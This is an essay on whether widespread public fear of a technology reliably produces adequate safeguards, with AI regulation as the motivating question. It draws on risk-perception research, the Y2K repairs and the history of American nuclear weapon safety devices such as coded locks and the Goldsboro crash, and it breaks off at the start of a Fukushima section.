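# Does widespread public fear of a technology reliably produce adequate safeguards?

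## The claim that fear leads to safeguards, and how to test it

People have feared many new technologies, from steam boilers to nuclear reactors, and governments and companies have often responded with safeguards. A safeguard is a device, rule or procedure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a pressure valve, a speed limit, a checklist or a switch that stops a machine. Artificial intelligence now raises the same fears. Some writers expect AI systems to get adequate safeguards because a frightened public will insist on them, as it did with earlier technologies. Others expect the safeguards to come late, miss the real danger or fall out of use.

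The claim can be tested against past cases. Nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical plants, automated trading and self-driving cars have all frightened people, and all have acquired safeguards. For many of these safeguards, investigators have since determined whether they suited the hazard, were kept in working order, and were used when needed.

### The case for expecting safeguards

The strongest version of the claim is that dangerous technologies seldom arrive all at once, and their early failures are small and visible. These failures frighten people, who then vote, sue and stop buying. That gives politicians and companies selfish reasons to act, and they can call on engineers who understand the hazard. The process may be clumsy, but it needs no unusual foresight, and it gets stronger as the danger grows. On this view, people who forecast disaster by assuming that today's negligence will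 continue leave out this reaction.

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert called this omission "sleepwalk bias", the tendency of forecasters to underestimate how hard people will work to avert a disaster. His examples include Marx's belief that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a revolution, predictions that resources would run out, and the year 2000 computer bug. The bias arises partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interfere with it. Forecasters also blur the line between predictions and warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. Since everyone knows that somebody will act, an unconditional prediction of disaster may move people more than a warning does, and so help make the prediction false.

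Schubert did not deny that people sometimes sleepwalk. When a reader of the essay brought up the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis, Schubert replied that the claim was only about how often people expect sleepwalking compared with how often it happens. Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the catastrophe comes too fast or is hard to observe in advance, voters have more immediate concerns, conflict or free-riding hinders action, or the technical problem proves harder than it looked. Schubert tentatively included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, among the dangers that are hard to observe in advance.

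In November 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, applied the argument to regulation. Within a single year, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had called an international summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading AI scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Barnett contrasted this response, which came while AI had done little harm, with the many stories of AI catastrophe that assume society will hardly notice the danger. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as the systems improved and public fear grew, and gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety regulations with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Barnett reasoned that AI would improve over years rather than overnight, which leaves time to study its failures,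 that people often listen to informed experts, and that people naturally care about staying alive.

Barnett predicted that regulation would come, but was much less sure that it would be good. Legislators who do not understand a technology can easily regulate it badly. Barnett's example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break a digital lock even where the copying infringed nobody's rights, and which some critics blame for discouraging research in cryptography. Barnett feared hasty, badly aimed rules more than an absence of rules, and conceded that ordinary regulation might fall short if the technical problem proved hard enough. President Trump revoked the Biden order, one of Barnett's pieces of evidence, in January 2025.

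Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, make a version of the claim that relies less on fear. They argue that safety requirements, often set by regulation, already slow the spread of AI where mistakes could do serious harm, and that society can regulate new dangerous uses as they appear. As a precedent, they cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden market plunge after which American markets got new circuit breakers. They also discuss a tool that the company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. They use it to explain why careful users adopt complex models slowly, but the example also counts against their argument, because those hospitals had already adopted the tool.

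### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people need more than evidence before they act. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky argues that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it lets everyone know that everyone else knows about the fire. He predicts that there will be warning signs of AGI, but that somebody will always be able to explain them away.

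By 2023 this claim looked too strong, because eminent scientists were talking about extinction in public and worry had become respectable without any single alarm. That change does not undermine two other arguments in the essay. First, Yudkowsky expected that a general panic, if one broke out, would focus on "relatively trivial dangers". Second, what the essay calls the law of continued failure holds that an institution incompetent enough to blunder massively and obviously will not become competent because of the next shock. For example, a country that uses nine-digit numbers as passwords for everyone's bank account will not repair the system properly after a hundred million of them leak, since a country able to do so would never have built it.

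In *The next decades might be wild* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn tells a story in which public demand for AI regulation produces ineffective laws. Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, professed low confidence in the story's details. In the 2030s, hackers steal and publish a drug company's AI model, and someone uses it to make a pathogen that kills about a thousand people. No major law follows, and news coverage moves to other topics within a week. Later the public does demand regulation, much as it did for banks after 2008. Governments respond with laws that "basically achieve nothing" except better approval ratings, because AI is hard to define in a statute, regulators have close ties to the companies, and nobody wants to endanger the tax revenue. Companies also quickly learn to game laws that require human oversight.

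Schubert found it implausible that people would forget. Oil spills are familiar, Schubert argued, but harm from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would make people worry about what comes next. That seems right, if incomplete, and in Hobbhahn's own story the public eventually demands action. So Hobbhahn and Barnett disagree more about what the laws will contain than about whether frightened people will get them.

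### What frightens people

Psychological research on which hazards people fear bears on that disagreement. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to judge 30 activities and technologies, from vaccination to nuclear power, and to rate each on nine characteristics, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Two factors explained most of the pattern in the ratings. One, "dread", covered hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. The other covered hazards that seem new, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. Slovic reported in a 1987 review that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce them.

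The number of deaths mattered less to lay people. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic's group compared people's judgments of risk with estimates of annual deaths for the 25 hazards that had them. Experts' judgments matched the estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and annual deaths as the same thing, while lay people's judgments matched the estimates only moderately.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online. The ranking of hazards had hardly changed in 35 years, and dread had more influence than before. On a scale where each person's least risky item scored 10, nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, though cars kill far more people. Yet participants said nuclear power would have to become about two and a half times safer, and motor vehicles five to eight times safer. This measure is noisy,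 since the same people wanted skiing to be at least seven times safer, but it suggests that what people dread most and what they most want fixed can differ. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on Slovic's link between dread and regulation.

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argued that people who vividly fear something focus on how bad the outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. In one experiment he discusses, people would pay only slightly more to avoid a near-certain electric shock than to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of one. People may also treat a real but dull risk as though it did not exist. As a result, the law restricts frightening hazards while neglecting ordinary ones.

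Public fear of a technology can be reasonable even when few deaths have been recorded. The technology may not yet have had its worst accident, and the traits that arouse dread, such as the power to kill many people at once, are sound reasons for caution. But a public that is right to be afraid can still press its government to guard against the wrong thing.

### Five links between fear and safety

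A safeguard is *adequate* if it prevents the harm, or keeps it small, in the conditions where the hazard arises. Public calm doesn't show that a safeguard is adequate, because people may relax for bad reasons. Fear *reliably* produces adequate safeguards if someone who knew only that the public was afraid could confidently predict them. A success rate of nine in ten is a reasonable standard for most machines, but far too low for nuclear weapons.

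Between a frightened public and a harm that does not happen, five things have to go right:

1. Fear leads to action. Somebody with the necessary power passes a rule, builds a device or changes a procedure.
2. The action fits the real hazard, and not merely the one in the newspapers.
3. The safeguard works. The valve opens at the right pressure, or the rule has inspectors behind it.
4. It stays on. Years later, when the fear has faded and the safeguard costs time or money, nobody has switched it off or found a way around it.
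5. Someone uses it in time. An automatic device may need no user, but a stop button needs a person who sees the trouble, knows about the button and dares to press it.

A chain like this can be much less reliable than its individual links. Suppose each of the five links holds 90 percent of the time, whether or not the others do. All five would then hold 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). If each link held 80 percent of the time, the figure would be 33 percent. For all five to hold 90 percent of the time, each would have to hold about 98 percent of the time. Society could therefore usually do well at each step and still often fail to produce adequate safeguards.

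The links are probably not independent. A well-funded inspectorate can strengthen several at once by writing rules that fit the hazard, testing the equipment and noticing when somebody disconnects it. When links are strong together, the chain holds more than 59 percent of the time, but no more than 90 percent, because it can't be more reliable than its weakest link. Links can also work against each other. A sensitive alarm catches more real emergencies but also gives more false alarms, which tempts people to turn it off. A new safeguard may reassure the public so much that nobody pays for its upkeep. In the worst case, where failures never overlap, a chain of five links holds only half the time if each link is 90 percent reliable, and never holds if each is 80 percent reliable.

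Engineers typically respond by installing more than one safeguard. If two independent chains each had a 59 percent chance of staying intact, at least one would do so 83 percent of the time. But safeguards against the same hazard usually result from the same burst of fear, and often depend on the same budget and operator, so the second adds less protection than it would if the two were independent.

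### Bypassed, disabled and unexercised

An inventory of safeguards counts every safeguard present, but some can protect nobody because they have been bypassed or disabled, either of which breaks the fourth link. A *bypassed* safeguard still works, but people or machines go around it. For example, a microwave oven has an interlock, a safeguard that blocks an action until a safe condition is met, so the oven will not heat until the door is shut. Someone who wedges the latch so that the oven runs with the door open has bypassed the interlock, which still works as designed. A *disabled* safeguard is one that somebody has switched off, often because it slows work or annoys people, as when someone takes the battery out of a smoke detector because burnt toast keeps setting it off.

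An *unexercised* safeguard is one that nobody has tried in realistic conditions, or that nobody uses when it is needed. The fire extinguisher in the hall may be empty, or it may be full and working but the family runs past it. The failure is in the fifth link, or in an undiscovered break in the third. It is the hardest failure to see from outside, because an untested extinguisher looks the same as a good one.

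The remedies differ. Better engineering may fix a bypass, and people may leave a device on if its design is less irritating. Only drills and tests will show whether a safeguard that has not been used works.

### The year 2000 bug

The Year 2000 computer problem is a favourite example of those who expect society to respond adequately to a threat. In the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was very expensive, programmers stored years as two digits and assumed that later machines would replace theirs before this mattered. Many of the programs stayed in use, and on 1 January 2000 they would read the year as "00" and might stop or produce wrong results. In February 1999 the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called this "a worldwide collective crisis" in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, had said in June 1998 that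 he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession (reprinted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*). With less than a year to go, the committee found that national emergency planning was only just beginning and that company boards still tended to leave the problem to their technicians.

The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending on the work at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent $8.5 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices with World Bank money, estimated private spending worldwide at $200 billion. The failures that followed were small. Some Medicare payments came late, some credit card companies billed people twice, a spy satellite lost part of its function, several places had trouble with emergency calls, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange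 had an outage. There were certainly more, because nobody gained by reporting them. The committee counted 32 countries that reported no incidents to the official monitoring site, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. According to the Deseret News article *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett told the Senate that people abroad were "simply embarrassed".

Critics of Y2K spending pointed out that countries that had spent little came through about as well as those that had spent a great deal. The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied that the spending gap was smaller than it seemed, because countries with more computers spent more. Yet its own index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems, still ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Its better argument is that countries that started late relied partly on the work of early spenders.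 In 1996 experts put the cost of repair at one to two dollars per line of code and expected it to pass four dollars by 1998, but automated tools brought it down to a few cents. Late starters paid the lower price and skipped searches that others had already made.

That accounts for much of the difference, but it does not show that the original fear was in proportion to the risk. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. By the last months of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least two thousand times lower. The Senate committee admitted some surprise at how few failures occurred abroad, but insisted that the effort at home had been justified. Both bodies had taken part in the campaign they were judging. The fairest reading is that the threat to financial and administrative software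 was real and people removed it, while the threat to power stations and telephone networks was much smaller than many had feared.

A more serious weakness of the episode as evidence for the general claim is that the circumstances were unusually favourable to safeguards. Everyone knew the date of the disaster, and no lobby could postpone it. Programmers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Each organisation was responsible for its own systems, stood to lose money if they failed, and had customers asking whether it was ready. Competitive pressure, the disadvantage of using a safeguard when rivals do not, was therefore weak, because a firm that skipped the repair risked losing business to one that had made it. None of Schubert's conditions for sleepwalking applied strongly.

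The bug was also a weak test of the last two links. A corrected date field can't be switched off, doesn't annoy anyone and doesn't depend on an operator using it at the right moment. Most safeguards have to stay in place for years while people grow bored with them, whereas this one only had to work once, on a night when technicians were standing by.

Managers, officials and programmers drove the Y2K repairs, rather than a frightened public. By the last months of 1999, the coordinators were mainly trying to keep the public calm because they feared bank runs and hoarding. The repairs show that organisations can respond well to an expert warning when their own losses are at stake. They are weaker evidence of what a frightened electorate can obtain from companies whose failures would harm other people.

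### Which cases get counted

The argument over the bug could not be fully settled, because nobody can inspect a disaster that did not happen. This creates a selection problem. After an explosion there are investigations, lawsuits and a long official report, whereas a valve that opens on time is recorded only as a line in a maintenance log. Anyone who collects well-documented cases will therefore collect mostly failures, and may conclude that safeguards seldom work. A commenter on Schubert's essay raised the same difficulty about warnings, saying that to find out whether forecasters are too gloomy, one would need a representative sample of warnings and their outcomes, which is very hard to gather.

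The bias runs in both directions. A stop button that would have failed also leaves no record if nobody ever needs it, and the plant's owners may count it as a success for decades.

Part of the remedy is to study successes as closely as failures. American reactors ran more safely in the decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. A study should examine these records alongside Bhopal and Fukushima, and ask in each case what people feared, what they built, and whether luck affected the outcome. Even then, a handful of cases can only show which steps between fear and adequate safeguards tend to fail and what has helped them succeed, but not how often each step succeeds.

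## Codes and switches on American nuclear weapons

Few technologies have frightened people as much as nuclear weapons. Besides nuclear war, people feared that a bomb would go off in a crash or a fire, or that somebody would use one without orders. In two films from 1964, American bombers set out to attack the Soviet Union against the president's wishes, because of a faulty device in *Fail Safe* and a deranged general in *Dr. Strangelove*.

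The engineers and officers who guarded against such events also had to make sure the weapons would work when ordered. A government wants its nuclear weapons always to explode when it gives the order and never otherwise. In *The final switch*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) took this formulation of the "always/never" dilemma from the journalist Eric Schlosser and noted that the two requirements can conflict. A lock is one more part that can break. Some of the first coded locks had batteries that ran down without warning, which left the weapons locked. Every safeguard therefore brings a military disadvantage, which looks larger if the other side does without the safeguard. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union was spending as much as the United States to prevent accidental launches.

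The dilemma worsened in the late 1950s. In earlier bombs the nuclear material stayed in a separate capsule until the crew armed the weapon, so anyone could see that the bomb was safe. The new "sealed-pit" weapons held it permanently inside a shell of high explosive, so they were ready for immediate use. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) collects papers that show differing opinions on the risk. In August 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero". Six months later a study at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical and safety parts of American nuclear weapons, described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Its main author, apparently a young physicist named Carl Carlson, thought that designers had to give up some safety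 to get useful weapons.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. The people guarding the weapon receive the code only when higher authority releases the weapon for use, so a thief or a mutinous soldier could not detonate it.

The idea reached the White House through Congress. In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, inspected NATO bases in Europe, where allied forces were preparing to use American weapons. They recommended electronic devices to improve custody and control of the weapons. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under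 way.

On 6 June 1962, Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands or on its way there, whether American or allied troops would fire it (White House, National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). The Joint Committee supported the decision but warned against fitting locks to all weapon systems before anyone had experience operating the locks.

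The locks thus went first to the weapons that foreigners might seize, while American commanders resisted locks on their own weapons for much longer. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, refused them in its bombs for almost twenty years. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by three physicists led by Sidney Drell, found that missile submarine crews still needed an outside order to fire but could physically fire without any outside information.

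### The eight zeros

The best-known story about nuclear codes concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile that SAC began to deploy in underground silos in 1962. According to the National Park Service, Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, responsible for ten missiles and, as a backup, for forty more. Early in 2004, Blair asked McNamara about the locks on the Minuteman missiles. McNamara was sure they had been installed and considered them essential.

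*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that Strategic Air Command (SAC) set the locks on its nuclear missiles to eight zeros, a combination everyone knew. The launch checklist instructed crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in anything else. SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying an authorised one. The locks had no real codes until 1977. Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him.

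When newspapers picked up the story in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the Pentagon's reply that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the eight dials on the launch-enabling panel "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch beside the dials, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition describes a new panel, a different normal setting and a new step in which the crew inserts an unlock code. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the change was made because SAC needed to end the launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling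 code from the centre, and from then on the code would arrive with the order to fire.

These documents establish that before 1977 the crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, and that the barrier to a launch without orders was the rule that two officers must be present and watch each other. They leave some doubt about whether the code was all zeros. The panel may have held another code, which the switch released while the dials were set to zero. If so, the Air Force's denial could be literally true but still misleading. There is also less evidence for the 1960s than for the 1970s, and the evidence for SAC's motive is mainly Blair's word.

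The Minuteman code acted on the launch system. Without it the crew could not launch the missile, but it did nothing to the warhead. It was therefore not strictly a permissive action link, which sits in the weapon and prevents it from arming, although Blair's 2004 column used that name. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding on permissive links for the Minuteman, according to a catalogue summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). McNamara may have remembered a planned measure as one that had been carried out.

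Whatever the Minuteman lock is properly called, it was kept at its opening combination, which disabled it as a safeguard, and the secretary of defense believed for forty years that it was on. As far as the SAC history shows, the real codes were introduced because of a plan to save money, not because of alarm about rogue officers. SAC wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. With only one officer awake, the two-person rule no longer protected the missiles, and SAC needed a technical substitute.

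### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had a yield of about four megatons, some 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The crew had not armed either of them. One bomb nevertheless went through almost the whole sequence that leads to an explosion, which Wellerstein reconstructs from a Sandia film and a review that Sandia completed in 1987:

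1. The bomb bay twisted as the aircraft came apart and pulled a safing pin out of the bomb. The pin came out only with a horizontal pull, which should have made an accident unlikely, but a lanyard ran from it to the cockpit so that the crew could remove it in flight.
2. As the bomb dropped out of the bay, a cable pulled free, and a generator that the pin had been blocking supplied the bomb with electricity.
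3. Switches that sense air pressure operated as the bomb fell.
4. The parachute opened, a timer ran down, and the batteries for the firing circuit came on.
5. The bomb hit the ground, and a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

The bomb did not explode because one more device, the ready-safe switch, was still set to "safe". A crew member had to send a 28-volt signal from the cockpit to change the setting, and nobody had sent one.

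The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The crash turned the indicator on its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts needed for a detonation. Searchers never recovered a part of this bomb that contained highly enriched uranium, and the government obtained an easement that prohibits digging there.

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 to check a popular account of it. Jones found errors in the account, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe. Jones also wrote in the memo that an electrical jolt could easily have shorted that switch. The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) quotes Jones's conclusion that this model of the Mark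 39 was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert. By Jones's count, three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed, according to Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, which draws on the Guardian's report.

The pressure switches and the timer did not exactly fail. They distinguish a falling bomb from one in storage, and this bomb was falling, so they operated just as they would have in an attack. A single cause therefore defeated several safeguards at once.

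The switch that held was not especially reliable either. In the Sandia film, an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which switches of this type had operated by accident. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many were in service, but that is a high count for the last safeguard against a hydrogen bomb exploding. Sandia was already replacing the lanyards when the bomber crashed, and its investigators asked for the work to go faster.

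### One in a million

Between 1961 and 1968 SAC kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Two more of these bombers crashed, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. High explosive detonated in both crashes and scattered plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) calls Thule the final straw, after which the United States ended the flights. Ending them was probably the simplest safeguard, because it kept the weapons on the ground. The Drell panel found that no accident with an American weapon dispersed plutonium in the following 22 years.

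In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee for atomic weapons, set numerical limits on the probability that faulty components would cause a nuclear explosion. In normal storage and operation the limit was one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it was one in a million per accident. A companion rule required that if the shell of high explosive around the nuclear material detonated at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT could not exceed one in a million.

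Earlier requirements had also included the figure of one in a million, but often without specifying whether it applied per weapon, per year or to the whole arsenal. If it applied per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 weapons could have had a one in a hundred chance of an accidental explosion. Under Walske's first limit, the same arsenal would have a chance of about one in 100,000 over its whole life. Under his second, a thousand accidents, each involving one weapon, would have a combined chance of about one in a thousand.

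No one could run enough crash tests to verify Walske's limit of one in a million, so engineers at Sandia looked for a design whose behaviour they could predict. By 1972 they had one, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. It encloses the parts that set off the weapon in a barrier that stray electricity cannot cross. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes in response to a coded signal from the operator, and the other closes when the weapon undergoes the motion of a real flight. Tests indicated that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the two fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), which meets Walske's limit.

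The design also includes a fail-safe called a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the weapon cannot explode without. It breaks down at a lower temperature than the strong links do, so a fire disables the weapon before the heat can open a path to the detonators.

The calculation assumes that the two links fail independently, and Goldsboro is a reason to be careful with that assumption. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft may move much like one that a crew has dropped on purpose. The motion-sensing link could then close, leaving only the coded link to prevent detonation. Even so, the coded link is far better than the switch of 1961, because a damaged cable can easily supply 28 volts but is very unlikely to produce the right code.

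### Why the older weapons waited

The new design entered the arsenal in 1977 in newly built bombs. In 1990, 22 years after Walske's letter, only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had it. The others did not meet the standard, and the Drell panel found no technical reason for the delay.

In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president at Sandia, signed a letter arguing that the government should retire or refit seven types of air-delivered weapon. The National Security Archive (2022), drawing on an internal history by Sandia safety engineer William Stevens, reports that officials in Washington responded with "mostly delaying actions". Some defence officials became angry when Sandia's engineers displayed weapon parts burned and crushed in tests, and took the display as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile.

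A formal review in the mid-1970s concluded that nobody could predict how likely the existing weapons were to explode in some kinds of accident. Because no accidental explosion had happened, senior officials decided they could do more studies and wait for better weapons rather than replace the whole arsenal. Sandia's engineers then named four types of weapon as urgent, including the B28 bomb. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle.

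On the night of 15 September 1980, a B-52 on alert at Grand Forks, North Dakota, caught fire with four B28 bombs and eight short-range missiles on board and burned for hours. The wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that the fire had come close to being "worse than Chernobyl", according to The War Zone's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe*.

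Money explains part of the delay. The programme for improving old weapons had a limited budget that gave priority to new ones, and officials could always point out that the old weapons would soon be retired. Stevens (2001) recalled in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that Sandia treated delivery dates for new weapons as absolute. Pentagon policy called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which put those requirements ahead of safety whenever the two conflicted.

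Some safety measures also reduced military performance. Besides the new switches, designers could use an insensitive high explosive that survives impacts at over 1,000 miles per hour, whereas the conventional kind can detonate at about 100. It releases only two thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead has to be bigger and heavier. For the Navy's Trident II missile, this would have meant either carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up perhaps a tenth of its range, or accepting somewhat smaller explosions. In 1983 the government chose the conventional explosive, judging the gain in safety to be minor because the missiles would be at sea or on isolated bases. The panel considered that judgment out of date by 1990. But the government had at least weighed a known trade-off, and the panel could find no such decision for most of the older bombs.

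### Good safeguards or good luck

There has been no accidental nuclear explosion, which seems to show that the safeguards worked, and at Goldsboro one of them did. The Drell panel praised the "extreme care and high professionalism" of the armed services, but it also called the system "successful—and lucky" and warned against letting the record lead to complacency.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories about organisations that run hazardous technology against the history of American nuclear forces. The more hopeful theory is that such organisations can operate almost without accidents if their leaders put safety first, install backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that when a system is complex and its parts affect one another quickly, some failures will combine in ways nobody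 foresaw. Sagan found a long list of close calls and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. Organisations hid their mistakes or reinterpreted them as successes, and backups sometimes created new dangers.

Sagan uses the Thule crash as an example of a backup that could have made things worse. SAC kept a bomber circling above its early-warning radar station at Thule so that, if headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. The plane that crashed was on this duty. If it had hit the station, or if one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with the station and the aircraft at the same time, as it would have in an attack.

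Todd La Porte, who helped develop the more hopeful theory, replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed organisations could abolish accidents, and had only described how some have so few. Close calls are also ambiguous evidence, because each can count as a near disaster or as a case in which the last safeguard held. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published in 1995 by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the weapons laboratories, put the risk of death from a nuclear weapons accident at roughly a millionth of that from other accidents. It argued that the drive for still safer designs protected jobs and funding more than the public. But the estimate rests on past deaths, and a single nuclear explosion could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

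The clean record proves little by itself, as a rough calculation shows. The United States has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons. If each had carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would still have been about even. At 9 percent per accident, it would have been one in twenty. The record is therefore compatible with a risk per accident tens of thousands of times higher than Walske's limit. The evidence is weaker still because the accidents differed greatly, and in several of the early ones the bomb did not contain its nuclear core and could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

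Confidence in the weapons has to come from knowing how they behave when they burn or break. Engineers know a good deal about this for weapons with the new design. They did not for the sealed-pit weapons on airborne alert in the 1960s, and Sagan's reading is more convincing for those weapons. The ready-safe switch worked at Goldsboro, but it was luck that the crash did not short it.

### Whose fear mattered

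The public feared nuclear weapons throughout these decades, but most of the safeguards came from people with security clearances. Members of Congress and their scientific consultants proposed the locks for weapons in Europe after an inspection tour. Sandia's engineers invented the new arming system, and SAC's accountants influenced the Minuteman codes more than voters did. The public could hardly have asked for a strong link or noticed that a code was missing. Jones's memo on Goldsboro did not reach newspaper readers until 2013.

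Officials feared how the public would react to an accident. Carlson's 1959 study warned that an accidental explosion might produce "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". This fear gave officials a motive to prevent accidents, but also to keep quiet about near misses. The government could not hide the crashes at Palomares and Thule, which spread plutonium on foreign soil and caused diplomatic trouble. Those crashes led to the safety review behind the 1968 standard. The Goldsboro crash had come closer to a nuclear explosion, but it led mostly to classified reports.

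Publicity mattered most at the end. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire might scatter plutonium from the SRAM-A, the short-range missile aboard the burning bomber at Grand Forks, or even cause a nuclear explosion. In May 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told a Senate subcommittee that the missile should be removed from bombers on alert. An Air Force spokesman insisted that it was "a safe weapon system", according to a Washington Post story carried by the Roanoke Times (1990). Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney ordered it off the alert bombers the next month and made the ban permanent by the end of the year. The end of the Cold War made this concession easier, and Senator John Glenn and the secretary of energy had already been pressing the matter in private. But the missile had stayed on alert through sixteen years of warnings inside the government, and it was removed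 within weeks of the story reaching the newspapers.

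## Fukushima: when reassuring the public discouraged preparation

Japanese electricity companies feared the kind of publicity that helped get the SRAM-A missile removed from American bombers. They avoided some safety measures partly because adding them might suggest that their reactors were unsafe. Public fear can therefore weaken safeguards if companies find it easier to calm people than to prepare for an accident.

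Japan had more reason than most countries to fear nuclear energy. American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and in 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But Japan also imported nearly all its oil, and after the oil shocks of the 1970s the government pressed ahead with nuclear power. By 2011 the country had 54 reactors, which supplied about 30 percent of its electricity.

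On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the outside power lines to the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and emergency generators started. After shutdown, a reactor still produces heat from radioactive decay and needs cooling for days. About fifty minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high flooded most of the generators and much of the wiring. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

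### The safety myth

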